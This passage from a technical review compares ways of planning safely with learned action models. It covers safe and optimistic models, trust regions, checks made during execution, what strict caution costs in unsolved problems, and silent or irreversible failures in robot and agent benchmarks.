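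The held-out sequences came from the training tasks, so these results don't contradict the objection about blind spots. In a more relevant experiment, Hansen and Wang used the first signal to choose 50 new trajectories in each of ten unfamiliar tasks, then retrained the model on them. On a scale from 0 to 1, a planner using the model scored 0.28 before retraining and 0.33 after. Retraining on trajectories from random actions instead lowered the score to 0.23, and using those from experts or human players raised it to 0.36. The signal was therefore useful outside the training tasks, although the experiment did not test whether it could identify individual errors there. Each score came from only three episodes per task.

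A planner can also be kept close to recorded behaviour without estimating the model's error. Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Back on Track*, built a planner that briefly takes over when a robot arm's usual controller stops making progress. Each candidate plan consists of 60 numbers, but 13 combinations of them account for 98% of the variation in the recorded actions. The planner starts from the controller's proposal and varies only those combinations. It succeeded in 80.9% of trials on four tasks, compared with 76.2% when it used generic smooth variations.

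Crosby and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces the exploitation of model errors but does not eliminate it. In one task, the model predicted that the robot would grasp a thin wine bottle, but the robot sometimes knocked it over. The restriction also covers only actions, not the states in which the robot takes them. Load is a familiar action, so such a rule would not stop the loader from attempting it with a flat battery.

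### A statistical assurance

SAM's proof covers every plan its model allows, however long, whereas a trust region gives a probability for each step, so the risk grows with the length of the plan. If errors were independent, a 50-step plan in which every step barely passed the 98% test would stay within tolerance throughout about 36% of the time. Steps well inside the region would do better. The bounds for MOPO and MOReL concern a policy's average return, so a policy can satisfy them and still fail badly in a particular run.

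These probabilities are reliable only if the estimator is calibrated, meaning that the steps it rates as 98% likely to be within tolerance are within tolerance 98% of the time. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often lead to worse policies that generalise poorly. Testing calibration on held-out logs has the same weakness as testing accuracy on them, because the planner may reach states the logs don't cover. The planner can also make the problem worse by favouring steps whose error the estimator underestimates.

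A fairer test is to run the chosen policies and compare the results with the predictions. Kidambi and colleagues did this in simulation throughout training, and the return in MOReL's pessimistic model never substantially exceeded the actual return. On a physical robot, this test requires carrying out plans that may fail.

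## The case for checking and correcting the model during execution

Safe action models and trust regions both fix, before execution, which predictions a planner may rely on. The third approach assumes that the model is wrong somewhere and uses the environment as the best evidence of where. The planner proposes a plan from the model's predictions, then uses observations to confirm the plan, stop it or correct the model.

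*Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, groups checks by when they happen. Checks before an action accept, reject or rank proposals; checks during the action signal whether to stop or adjust; and checks afterwards help explain what happened. The loader could read its battery gauge before a lift, track the package's height while lifting, and then confirm that the package is in the truck.

### Committing only to observed facts

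Active Epistemic Control, Qu's method for agents that observe only part of their surroundings, does most of its checking before a plan starts. A language model proposes several plans and lists the preconditions of each. The agent keeps one store for observed facts and another for a world model's guesses, and works through the preconditions as follows:

1. Choose a precondition that is in neither store.
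2. Use the world model to estimate the probability μ that it holds, and the uncertainty σ of that estimate, from the observed facts alone.
3. If μ is close to 0.5 or σ is above a threshold, check the fact in the environment and store the answer as observed.
4. Otherwise, store the likelier answer as a guess.
5. Discard every plan that needs the opposite answer, and repeat.

Suppose one plan collects package b from the dock and another collects it from a shelf. If the model guesses with high confidence that b is on the dock, the agent can drop the shelf plan without looking. Before the agent can start the dock plan, though, a verifier must check it against observed facts and whatever follows from them. A wrong guess can therefore make the agent discard a good plan, but the verifier won't approve a bad plan because of it. Guesses are also never used as input to later guesses, so one wrong guess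 can't lead to another.

Checking a fact may take several actions and change the environment, as when the agent opens a cupboard to look inside. It can also give a wrong answer. If ε(p) is the chance that the stored answer for a fact p is wrong, Qu proves that

P(the plan is feasible) ≥ 1 − Σ ε(p),

where the sum covers every fact the agent observed after the start. With five such facts and a 1% error for each, the plan is feasible with a probability of at least 95%. With 50 facts, the bound falls to 50%.

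The bound follows because a sound verifier approves only feasible plans when all the stored facts are correct. An infeasible plan can therefore be approved only if at least one fact is wrong, and the probability of that is at most the sum of each fact's probability of being wrong. The bound does not depend on the world model's errors.

The important assumption is that the verifier is sound. If the language model leaves `charged` out of the preconditions of `Load(b)`, the formula still gives 95%, but a lift with a flat battery will fail.

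Qu tested the method on ALFWorld, a simulated household with 134 test tasks such as cooling an apple and putting it in the microwave. Its average success rate across six types of task was 98.7%, compared with 98.3% for the best earlier agent, a difference too small to mean much. Tests with parts of the method removed are more informative. The failure rate rose from 2% to 9% without the verifier, and to 4% without the rule for choosing between checking and guessing.

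The high success rate also depended on learning from failures. The agent began at 88% and reached about 98% after three or four rounds. Between rounds, Qu used failed episodes to recalibrate the world model and repair verifier rules that observations had contradicted. A verifier that needs such repairs isn't sound yet, so the bound didn't strictly apply.

### Gates between the plan and the robot

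A simpler check compares each proposed action with a short list of rules. Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, wrote about 250 lines of code that screen a language model's plans for a simulated household robot. The code keeps track of where the robot is, what it has found, what it is holding, and which objects are open or switched on. Typical rules are:

- To pick something up, the robot must have found an object and have an empty hand.
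- To put something down, it must be holding an object and have reached the right place.
- To put something into a container, the container must be open.

The gate checks the plan step by step, updating its record with each action's expected effects. At the first violation, it returns a specific reason, such as a pick with no search before it, and the language model rewrites that part of the plan. If an action fails during execution, the language model rewrites only the remaining steps of the current sub-goal. In tests with injected failures, every method recovered, but this method needed an average of 1.18 calls to the language model, compared with 2.87 to 3.71 for methods that replanned everything.

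Across four language models and 38 tasks, the gate blocked 206 actions. For a planner with no other checks, the share of steps that the simulator accepted rose by 10.7 percentage points. The gate has no access to the simulator's decisions about which steps to accept, so this gain doesn't just reflect the gate's own rules. For three planners that already worked in a more structured way, the gains were smaller and not statistically significant.

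The gate is in effect a small hand-written action model, so it catches only violations of the rules it includes. Bui and colleagues also tried to learn the rules from recorded successes and failures, and recovered 14 of 16. On a separate household benchmark, the gate removed redundant steps but didn't increase the number of goals achieved.

*Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026) replaces the written rules with a learned critic network. A language model that can interpret images proposes three plans for a robot arm, and a world model predicts the result of each. The critic then scores whether the predicted steps are coherent and whether the goal is met at the end. If no plan passes, the language model tries again, up to twice. If there is still no passing plan, the robot carries out the best one anyway.

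The arm had to sort, arrange and stack coloured blocks in six tasks, with ten trials of each.

| Method | Successes out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Verify2Act | 50 |
| The same procedure with an earlier world model, RLA-WM | 37 |
| Language model alone | 32 |
| World model that generates images | 28 |

These figures overstate how effective the checking was. The language model alone produced a correct plan in 56 of its 60 trials, so better plans could have saved at most four more. The rest of its 18-trial gap with Verify2Act arose while the arm was carrying out correct plans, and both systems used the same low-level skills. The trials don't show why the arm failed less often with Verify2Act.

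With RLA-WM, the robot carried out 38% of its plans without the critic's approval. These succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for approved plans, so approval did not predict success. Verify2Act's critic approved every plan that the robot carried out, and all of them were correct. But in a harder simulated task, assembling nuts in a cluttered scene, only 62% of the plans it approved succeeded.

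Like the gate in *SAGE*, Verify2Act runs its check without observing the result in the environment. It checks one set of predictions with another, so the earlier objection about shared blind spots also applies.

### Planning around known errors

A robot can also use the result of each action to avoid repeating a mistake. *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (Vemula, Oza and colleagues, 2020) presents CMAX, an algorithm that compares the new state with the predicted one after every action. If they differ, CMAX leaves its model unchanged but adds that pair of state and action to a list and gives it a cost equal to the total number of states. The cost of a step is normally at most 1, so the planner will choose any route without a listed pair over a route with one.

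Suppose the loader's model lacks the precondition *charged*, and packages a and b are on the dock. Each package can be in two places and the battery can be full or flat, so there are eight states. The robot loads a, tries to load b, and observes that nothing has changed. CMAX then raises the cost of loading b in that state from 1 to 8, the number of states. The planner now has the robot recharge before loading b, and the robot finishes the job in four attempted actions instead of the ideal three.

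Vemula and colleagues prove that the robot always reaches its goal under the following conditions:

- Actions have no random effects.
- The goal is reachable from every state, so no mistake is irreversible.
- At every moment, some route to the goal in the model avoids all the pairs on the list.
- The planner's initial estimates of the remaining cost are consistent and never too high.

If the planner can search all the states before each action, the robot needs at most S × (X + 1) steps, where S is the number of states and X the number of wrongly modelled pairs. The loader's model has eight states and four wrong pairs, so the limit is 8 × 5 = 40 steps.

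In one experiment, a PR2 robot had to move a dumbbell that its model treated as light. The arm couldn't lift it over an obstacle, so the planner found a route behind the obstacle, which took 36 steps, compared with 26 for a light block. In a simulated pushing task with obstacles missing from the model, CMAX succeeded in 16 of 20 trials. Two methods that tried to learn corrections to the model succeeded in 3 and 10 trials, and a planner with an accurate model succeeded in 17.

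Avoiding a model's errors works less well when there are many of them. On a simulated grid where 80% of the cells were icy but the model included no ice, Vemula and colleagues' robot took 2,869 steps on average. A planner that updated its model took 2,185, and a learner that didn't plan with a model took 996.

The third condition fails if the only way to the goal uses an action that the model gets wrong. A successor, *CMAX++* (2020), can still use such actions by learning from experience how good their results are, but it may have to carry them out many times first. CMAX also learns no general rule. A loader using its basic form would make the same mistake with packages c and d, because the failure it recorded belongs to a different state.

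### Optimistic models and exploration

An agent can learn a general rule by using failures to correct the action model itself. Many such agents start with an optimistic model, which allows an action unless the evidence so far rules it out. *RAMP*, by Benyamin, Mordoch and colleagues, describes an extreme case, an algorithm by Sarath Sreedharan and Michael Katz. It starts with a model in which every action works everywhere and can make any fact true. Its first plans rarely work, but each attempt adds evidence for correcting the model.

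With an optimistic model, the planner's tendency to exploit errors becomes useful because executing the flawed plan exposes a missing precondition. Suppose the model has the loader's effects right but contains no preconditions. The planner proposes the shortest plan, Load(a) followed by Load(b). The first lift works, but the second fails because the battery is flat. As in the earlier example, this failure identifies charged as a precondition.

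Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning*, combine an optimistic model with a safe one in an algorithm called NOAM. For each new problem, it proceeds as follows:

1. Look for a plan with the safe model, which N-SAM learns from the successes so far. If there is one, carry it out.
2. Otherwise, look for a plan with the optimistic model and try it.
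3. If that fails, or there is no such plan, explore by trying actions whose outcome is still unknown.
4. Update both models with the results.

The optimistic model must be consistent with failed actions, and the safe model helps identify which kind of precondition was unmet. The safe model's preconditions include all the real ones, so if an action fails even though all its true-or-false preconditions in that model held, a numeric precondition must have been unmet, such as having enough charge. NOAM then draws a boundary that separates the failure from all the recorded successes.

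The two models also show which experiments are unnecessary. Trying an action that the safe model allows teaches nothing about its preconditions, because it is certain to work. Other actions are certain to fail. Suppose the loader has lifted 10 kg at full charge but failed to lift 30 kg at 60%. It doesn't need to try 50 kg at 20%, because that lift would fail too. The real preconditions are linear inequalities, so if the loader could lift both 10 kg at full charge and 50 kg at 20%, it could also have lifted 30 kg at 60%, which is exactly halfway between them.

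Mordoch and colleagues tested NOAM in nine domains with numeric variables. In each domain, NOAM learned two models from 80 problems, and planners then used them to try to solve 20 new problems. The researchers repeated this five times with different splits.

| Domain | Solved with safe model (%) | Solved with optimistic model (%) | Optimistic plan had an action that failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
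| Counters | 97 | 97 | 3 |
| Depots | 71 | 94 | 1 |
| Driverlog | 53 | 100 | 0 |
| Farmland | 95 | 91 | 5 |
| Pogo | 81 | 24 | 76 |
| Rovers | 50 | 88 | 0 |
| Sailing | 71 | 63 | 17 |
| Satellite | 24 | 71 | 2 |
| Sword | 96 | 93 | 7 |

The optimistic model solved more problems in four domains and fewer in another four, so neither model is better overall. In Pogo, a crafting task from Minecraft, about three quarters of the optimistic model's plans failed.

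Sword, another Minecraft task, shows how an optimistic model can make wrong predictions. Crafting adds four sticks to those the agent already has, but during training the agent never had any when it crafted them. Both models therefore learned that crafting sets the number of sticks to four. The safe model kept the precondition that the agent must have no sticks, so its prediction was correct. The optimistic model dropped that precondition and predicted the wrong number whenever the agent already had some.

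Choosing informative actions usually helped. While learning Pogo, NOAM solved 75% of its training problems, compared with 24% when it explored at random. In Rovers, however, random exploration did better, solving 67% compared with 56%. An agent that used only the optimistic model also beat NOAM in Rovers and Satellite. Mordoch and colleagues explain that NOAM solved some problems with safe plans, from which it learned nothing new, while the other agent kept running risky ones.

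The algorithm in *RAMP* also starts with a safe model. When the planner can't find a plan with that model, a reinforcement learning policy takes over, and its successes and failures become training data for the model. The planner's plans in turn help train the policy.

### When a failure has several explanations

The loader's failed lift had only one possible cause, but many failures have several. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (Hwang and Won, 2026) warns that an agent that picks one repair and treats it as certain may cause another failure later. Their method keeps every repair that fits the observations and gives each a weight. The controller then compares the expected costs of trying a route, testing a condition first, and using a backup that always works.

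In one recorded case, the backup cost 8 and a test cost 1. Based on the weighted repairs, the test had a 27.8% chance of a good result, which would cut the expected cost of the job from 8 to 3.41. The expected saving was therefore 0.278 × 4.59 ≈ 1.28, slightly more than the cost of the test. A test that can't change the decision saves nothing and is never worth running, even if it reveals a lot about the model. In this case the result was good, and the controller finished the job at a total cost of 4.25, including the test.

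On 24 simulated devices, keeping the alternatives reduced costs by only 2.14% overall compared with trusting the single repair a language model proposed. Tests could also cost more than they saved if the controller had to reset the device each time and used the answer for only one job.

A failure may also have a cause that the model cannot express. In *EMPIRIC*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a robot agent a physics engine that lacked effects such as glue and wind. The agent predicts the result of each action and then checks the prediction. If no setting of the existing model explains what happened, the agent writes new code. For example, two glued blocks may come apart in one lift and stay together in the next, even though they looked the same before each lift. The agent can explain this by adding a hidden variable for how long the blocks have been touching and a threshold after which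 the glue holds.

The agent solved every task in every run across five simulated domains, and it took fewer steps than three other agents. On a physical robot, it learned the force of a fan's wind and the masses of dominoes. Learning hidden quantities like these could remedy unrecorded preconditions, which SAM and its relatives can't handle, as long as the quantities follow from things the robot can observe.

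Sometimes the observation is wrong and the model is right, so a method that deletes every contradicted hypothesis can lose the correct one after a single bad reading. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents an algorithm called OHCAM that avoids this. Each wrong prediction multiplies a hypothesis's weight by a number ε between 0 and 1, and more complicated hypotheses start with lower weights. If ε is 0.1, a correct rule contradicted by two faulty readings keeps a hundredth of its weight, while a false rule with ten wrong predictions keeps a ten-billionth. OHCAM then chooses actions for which the remaining hypotheses predict different results.

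Jewett and colleagues' algorithm learned from 100 actions in each of six simulated domains, and its models then solved at least 96% of new tasks in five domains and 70% in the sixth. On a Kinova robot arm, where about 5% of the data were wrong, it learned from 250 actions in each of two tabletop domains and then solved all 15 test tasks. Unlike SAM, the algorithm returns the most probable model, with no guarantee that plans made with it will work.

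### What failures teach and what they cost

The main argument for learning during execution is that failures provide information missing from logs of successful actions. Mordoch and colleagues point out in their work on N-SAM that learning preconditions from such logs means learning from positive examples only. SAM had to require a supervisor because one was present at every recorded lift, but a single attempt without the supervisor can show whether the loader needs one. The supervisor is unnecessary if the lift works and required if it fails with everything else unchanged.

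In Aineto and Scala's framework, a failed action provides information only about preconditions, while a successful one also provides information about effects. Mordoch and colleagues prove that failures can't widen a safe model's numeric preconditions, so the safe model in NOAM ignores them. Failures still help indirectly by steering exploration towards actions that might work, and the actions that succeed widen the safe model.

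All this depends on the agent being able to fail often without serious harm. NOAM relies on the assumptions that a failed action leaves the state unchanged and that the agent detects the failure, although some failures raise no error. For each problem that neither model solved, the agent explored until it had made 100 successful steps or 50,000 failed attempts, which is practical only in a simulator.

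Irreversible failures are harder to allow for. In one of Liang and colleagues' domains, a balloon can burst on the ceiling, which ends the attempt. The agent may restart a training task after such a failure, but in a test task the failure ends the whole run. A hospital can't start again after a patient reacts badly to a medicine. In such settings, an agent like NOAM could use only its safe model and would have to leave any problem that model can't solve.

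## How many solvable problems caution gives up

An agent that plans only with a safe model gives up some problems it could solve with a looser one. SAM's sample bound limits this loss only when there are many logs, so researchers have to measure the loss when they have fewer.

### A benchmark of 20 domains

Stern and colleagues compared four learners on 20 domains from the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. For each domain, they recorded ten logs of a planner that knew the real rules but had a 20% chance of taking a random action at each step. The logs were 5 to 45 states long, and every action appeared in them at least once.

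The researchers then generated ten new problems per domain and kept those that the planner could solve with the real rules within 60 seconds. They ran the planner on these problems again with each learned model. The solving ratio is the share of problems for which the planner found a plan that works, and the false-plan ratio is the share for which it returned a plan that doesn't work. It returned no plan for the rest.

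One of the learners was SAM. Another, OffLAM, is looser because it assumes that no action ever requires a fact to be false. The other two, NOLAM and ROSAME, can handle logs with errors, but these logs had none. ROSAME uses a neural network, which the researchers did not tune. Averaged over the 20 domains, the results were:

| Learner | Solved (%) | False plan (%) | No plan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
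| SAM | 79.5 | 0 | 20.5 |
| OffLAM | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| NOLAM | 75 | 5 | 20 |
| ROSAME | 53.7 | 16.7 | 29.6 |

The averages combine very different results across domains. SAM solved every problem in 13 domains and 80% to 90% in three more, but at most 20% in Elevators, Rovers, NoMystery and TPP. Those four domains account for about nine tenths of the problems it failed to solve. OffLAM solved every problem in 18 domains and none in the other two, Childsnack and Goldminer, where every plan was false.

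SAM did better than its worst-case bound. Even for the small delivery domain described earlier, the bound guarantees losses below 5% only with at least 324 logs, and it gives no guarantee with ten.

### An effect that no log showed

OffLAM failed in Childsnack because of a software limitation that has little to do with caution. Childsnack's rules refer to one particular object by name. Of the four programs, only SAM could handle this, so OffLAM and NOLAM both missed a precondition.

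Goldminer is a better test. One of its actions makes a fact false, but the logs contain no example of that change. Similarly, suppose that lifting a package releases the truck's parking brake, but the brake was already off at every recorded lift. Neither SAM nor OffLAM would learn the effect. SAM would keep "brake off" as a precondition, as it did with the truck's open door, but OffLAM can't express that condition. OffLAM's model would allow a lift with the brake on and predict that the brake stays on, so the plan would fail at a later step that needs the brake. In Goldminer, SAM and NOLAM required the fact to be false before the action, and both solved every problem.

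This can only happen if an action removes a fact that it doesn't require. Load removes charged but requires it, so the battery was charged before every recorded Load and the log shows it draining each time. Only three of the 20 domains have actions that remove a fact without requiring it, and OffLAM solved everything in the other two.

OffLAM's assumption that no action requires a fact to be false also holds in all 20 domains. Part of its lead over SAM therefore comes from this assumption, which may be wrong elsewhere. It is wrong for the loader, whose Recharge action requires a flat battery.

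### Conditions that nobody needed

SAM solved no problems in TPP, which is about buying goods at markets, or in NoMystery, a delivery domain. Stern and colleagues attribute SAM's failures mainly to unnecessary negative preconditions. For example, if no recorded package was fragile, SAM makes "not fragile" a precondition for loading, so the planner can't load a fragile package.

TPP has an action with seven parameters, the most in the benchmark. An action with more parameters can involve more facts, so it is less likely that all the irrelevant ones will vary across ten logs. SAM's model of TPP contained contradictory preconditions, which no state could satisfy.

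The researchers also measured how many of the actions that were really possible each model allowed, using 100 new logs per domain. For SAM, this was a poor guide to the number of problems solved:

| Domain | Possible actions allowed by SAM's model (%) | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 27 | 0 |
| NoMystery | 67 | 0 |
| Rovers | 75 | 20 |
| Satellite | 77 | 100 |
| Elevators | 87 | 10 |

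A single forbidden step blocks a plan, but a planner can often find another way to the goal. It can therefore solve every problem even with a model that forbids many actions, as in the Satellite domain.

### Why resemblance to the real rules misleads

Many earlier studies judged a learned model by comparing its text with the real rules. Precision is the share of learned preconditions that are real, and recall is the share of real preconditions that the model includes. Neither predicted which models could solve problems:

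| Learner and domain | Precision | Recall | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, Goldminer | 0.39 | 0.98 | 100 |
| SAM, NoMystery | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0 |
| OffLAM, Goldminer | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0 |
| OffLAM, Childsnack | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0 |

These scores weight every precondition equally. But a model can have dozens of harmless extra preconditions, such as requiring that a package on the dock not be in the truck, while a single missing effect can ruin every plan.

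Testing predictions on new logs didn't reveal the problem either. OffLAM's Goldminer model had a rounded score of 1.00 for predicting both which actions were possible and what they would do, yet every plan made with it failed. The new logs came from a planner that knew the real rules, so they may not have included the states where OffLAM's plans failed.

### Refusals and time-outs

A planner can fail to return a plan because the model contains none or because it runs out of time. The benchmark's averages combine these two cases, but its software now reports them separately, according to the *Problem solving* page of AMLGym's documentation. The software also calculates the false-plan ratio as a share of the plans produced rather than of all problems, which can raise the figure. In Rovers, ROSAME solved no problems and returned false plans for 4% of them, so 100% of its plans were false.

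Mordoch and colleagues also separated the two outcomes for the safe and optimistic models that NOAM learned. Averaged over their nine numeric domains, the results were:

| Model | Solved (%) | No plan exists in the model (%) | Timed out (%) | Plan had an action that failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 71 | 10 | 19 | 0 |
| Optimistic | 80 | 0 | 7 | 12 |

The table omits a few Farmland plans that missed a numeric goal because of imprecise arithmetic. This affected 4% of the Farmland problems, even with the safe model.

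About two thirds of the safe model's losses were time-outs, including all of its losses in Driverlog. Its success rate there fell as training continued, possibly because its preconditions had become more complicated. A faster planner or a simpler way of writing the same preconditions might allow some of these problems to be solved in time without making the model less safe.

A manufacturing study suggests that complicated preconditions slow a planner more than strict ones do. Heesch, Ludwig and colleagues, in *Learning Sound and Complete Preconditions in Complex Real-World Domains*, learned when a robot may place inserts on a car window, using 1,000 recorded states. They compared three kinds of precondition:

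- The strictest allowed only the recorded states.
- The loosest allowed any recorded combination of facts with any numbers inside a single convex hull.
- The third used a separate hull for each combination of facts.

Separate hulls matter if, for example, the loader can lift at any charge when plugged in but needs at least a half-full battery when unplugged. A single hull would allow it to lift unplugged at 10% charge.

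Heesch and colleagues found that, in the hardest version of the task, planning took 1.7 seconds with the strictest preconditions, 535 seconds with a single hull and 48 seconds with separate hulls. They did not report what share of problems each approach solved, so their figures don't show how many solvable problems go unsolved because of strict preconditions.

### How the loss changes with data

Cautious learning leaves more solvable problems unsolved when the rules are complicated and data are scarce. Jewett and colleagues tested Conditional-SAM, the safe learner for effects that depend on conditions, after 100 recorded actions per domain. It solved 98% to 100% of tasks in two domains, 82% in Miconic and 60% in Briefcase, but only 10% in CityCar and none in Nurikabe. Their own learner, OHCAM, which has no safety guarantee, solved 70% in CityCar and 96% in Nurikabe. They explain that Conditional-SAM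 had too little data. OHCAM also chose its own actions, while Conditional-SAM learned from expert logs, so caution wasn't the only difference between them.

The loss should be smaller when new problems resemble the logged ones. For actions with random outcomes, Deng proves in *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning* that if the logs show agents achieving goals from some source, the safe model will very probably contain plans for goals from the same source.

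Aineto and Scala tracked safe and complete models as the data grew. In each of four domains, they learned from half of their recorded successes and failures and tested the models on the other half. They scored each model with

F1 = 2T / (2T + W + M),

where T is the number of actions the model rightly allowed, W the number it wrongly allowed and M the number it wrongly forbade. W is always zero for a safe model and M for a complete one.

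The complete model generally scored higher at first, and the safe model overtook it later. The safe model did better in the block-stacking domain, where failures outnumbered successes 13 to 1. The complete model did well in Miconic and Satellite, where the ratio was below 3 to 1. Aineto and Scala explain that frequent failures tend to mean the real preconditions are strict, and so closer to the safe model's.

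This test doesn't show how many problems each model would solve, because the researchers didn't use the models for planning. The score also penalizes a wrongly allowed action no more than a wrongly forbidden one, which is unrealistic if the first breaks a package and the second only causes a delay.

A complete model can also show when the safe model's caution gave up nothing, because a problem with no plan in the complete model is unsolvable. Aineto and Scala (2026), in *Learning Numeric Action Models with Anytime Guarantees*, extend both safe and complete models to rules with numbers, with guarantees that hold at every stage of learning.

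### When caution pays

Whether a safe model is worth using depends on how much a false plan costs compared with a refusal. Suppose a refusal costs $10 because a worker has to load the truck by hand, and a false plan costs f dollars. Over 100 problems with the benchmark's average results, SAM's 20.5 refusals would cost $205 and OffLAM's 10 false plans would cost 10f dollars, so OffLAM is cheaper if f is below $20.50. If a false plan only wastes some time and costs $15, OffLAM's total is $150, but if it breaks something and costs $200, the total is $2,000.

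More generally, let r be the cost of a refusal. Let N_safe and N_loose be the shares of problems for which each model gives no plan, and F the looser model's share of false plans. The safe model is cheaper when

f / r > (N_safe − N_loose) / F.

Time-outs count as refusals here, because the user gets no plan either way.

| Comparison | N_safe − N_loose (%) | F (%) | Break-even f / r |
|---|---|---|---|
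| SAM and OffLAM, 20 domains | 20.5 | 10 | 2.05 |
| The same without Childsnack | 21.6 | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| NOAM's two models, nine domains | 21.6 | 12.3 | 1.75 |
| NOAM's two models, Depots only | 24 | 1 | 24 |
| NOAM's two models, Pogo only | 19 | 76 | 0.25 |

A false plan is usually at least as bad as a refusal, since the job isn't done in either case. The safe model is therefore the better choice in almost any use when the break-even ratio is below 1, as in Pogo. In Driverlog, the optimistic model solved everything and gave no false plans, so it was better however bad a false plan would be. Leaving out Childsnack doubles the benchmark's ratio, so that average depends heavily on a single domain.

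An operator can also use both models, as NOAM does, and turn to the looser one only when the safe one gives no plan. In the benchmark, this would have solved every problem without a false plan, because SAM solved every problem in the two domains where OffLAM's plans were false, and OffLAM solved every problem elsewhere. There were only two such domains, so this result could easily be luck.

After a refusal, the looser model's plan is worth trying if its chance of failure is below r/f, which is 5% if a false plan is 20 times as bad as a refusal. That chance is hard to estimate in a new domain. OffLAM's plans failed in 10% of cases on average, but within each domain either all of them worked or none did. In Goldminer, its predictions were nearly perfect even though all its plans failed.

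An operator who can tolerate one false plan could learn a lot from a single trial. For a hospital that can't, the planner's refusal might do little harm if a doctor can plan the treatment instead, but a lot if the patient would otherwise go untreated.

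## Whether failures are noticed in time to recover

The harm a false plan does depends largely on whether someone notices the failure in time to recover. If the loader stops with an error, the planner can add the missing Recharge and lose only a few minutes. If the loader fails silently, the truck may leave before anyone looks inside. If the package breaks, even noticing at once doesn't help. Replanning is therefore a good answer to wrong preconditions only when failures are both visible and reversible.

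### Clean and silent failures

Ordinary logs can't show how often actions fail silently, because they record these failures as successes. Althoubi therefore specified the correct result of each test action in advance and compared it with the actual result. One test used 640 code edits. Some edits identified the place to change by quoting the existing text, and others by giving line numbers or the name of a function. Althoubi then altered the files slightly, as a colleague might after an agent reads a file but before it edits it.

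| How the edit identifies its target | Correct after the file changed (%) | Silent failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 17.6 | 0 |
| Text, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1 | 0 |
| Most similar text | 97.7 | 2.3 |
| Line numbers | 0 | 99.1 |

Nearly all the other edits failed cleanly. Edits by function name changed the wrong function in 12.7% of cases even when the file had not changed, because some files contained two functions with the same name.

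Silent failures from choosing the most similar text rose to 39% for edits with several parts, although the method otherwise looks like the best compromise. Althoubi's own tool accepts an approximate match only if it is very close and clearly better than the runner-up. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it carried out only 51% of single edits to altered files, compared with 98% for the looser method, and the edits it refused were valid.

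Althoubi also tested checks on whether a typed command is well formed, whether the program exists, and whether the program's help text lists the options used. Together, the checks flagged 95.8% of invalid commands, but also 10.0% of valid ones. Every false alarm came from the check on options, because the software that read the help texts had missed some real options. Skipping the most ambiguous options cut false alarms to 7.0%. No additional errors were missed, but none could have been, because no error in the test involved those options.

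A false alarm usually makes the agent retry once, which is a minor problem compared with a corrupted file. Alarms are less useful for commands than for edits, because many invalid commands produce an error message anyway.

Althoubi created all of these errors artificially. The only real model output in the study was 42 commands and 9 edits, all valid. The figures therefore measure how risky each kind of edit is once a file has changed, but not how often agents fail silently in practice.

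### Failures that violate no precondition

An agent can also carry out every action as intended and still ruin the result. In an example from *SIMMER*, a robot slices raw chicken on a board, cooks the chicken, and then prepares a salad on the same unwashed board. Every stated precondition holds and nothing raises an error, but bacteria have spread from the chicken to the board and then to the salad. Washing the board afterwards won't make the salad safe.

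The benchmark's simulator tracks hidden changes like these across 77 actions and 262 objects. Six language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (both since replaced by newer models), wrote plans for 100 cooking tasks. Depending on the model, 29% to 56% of plans contained a latent failure, and 20% to 45% contained an irreversible one. The best model produced a plan with no failures of any kind for only 17% of tasks.

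The researchers also tested whether feedback during execution helps. ReAct and Inner Monologue are methods in which a language model observes the result of each step before choosing the next one. With GPT-5.4, they nearly eliminated immediate failures but increased latent ones:

| Method | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan | Irreversible failures per plan | Plans with no failures (%) |
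|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan written in advance | 1.75 | 1.11 | 0.55 | 13 |
| Inner Monologue | 0.28 | 1.91 | 0.81 | 15 |
| ReAct | 0.06 | 1.98 | 0.76 | 10 |
| Foresight | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 54 |

*SIMMER* attributes the increase to the extra actions that replanning adds, each of which can spread contamination without any signal. The experiment didn't test this explanation separately, but it shows that an agent can respond to every error message and still produce more unsafe meals.

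Foresight, the benchmark's own method, prompts the model to predict what each action will change, check for hazards, and revise the action if necessary, all without feedback from the environment. Predicting changes without checking for hazards left latent failures at 1.13 per plan, about the same as before. Checking for hazards without predicting changes cut them to 0.55. Tracking the state of the kitchen therefore wasn't enough without also looking for the right hazards. A safe action model has the same limitation if its list of facts has no entry for contamination.

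### How far a false belief travels

A silent failure leaves the agent with a false belief about the state, which can affect its later decisions. *Grounded Iterative Language Planning* (Song and Cai, 2026) gives the example of a workflow with six tasks. At the third step, the agent records task 3 as completed when it is still pending. It then tries task 5, which depends on task 3, and the environment rejects the action. The agent responds with three more false claims about the state and runs out of time.

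"Propagation depth" is the average number of later steps that rely on a false belief before the agent recovers or the episode ends. It was 2.45 steps for an agent that replanned as it went. The agent's chance of making an error rose from 24% at the first step to 39% at the tenth.

Their remedy, which they later renamed Hybrid-WM, adds a small neural network trained on real transitions. The language model chooses an action and predicts what it will change, and the network makes its own prediction. If the two overlap too little, the language model receives a list of the differences and has to reconsider. Suppose a prediction is wrong with probability p, the comparison detects a wrong prediction with probability α, and the model then corrects it with probability β. The probability of an error that remains is

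p(1 − αβ).

With α at 0.9 and β at 0.5, for example, 55% of the errors remain.

In simulated tests, Hybrid-WM raised the success rate from 66.8% to 83.8%. The simulation imitated a language model's mistakes using settings from only five real episodes, so these figures and the 2.45 steps are rough estimates. In live tests with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the share of false claims about the state fell from 17.6% to 3.5%, but the agent completed every task with or without the correction. It received the true state before each decision, which may explain why its false beliefs did little harm. These results support replanning where an agent can see the whole state, but they provide little evidence about a loader with a faulty gauge.

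The correction also worked much less well in a live test on a different kind of task, following links in a database of facts. The share of false claims there fell only from 88.8% to 79.7%.

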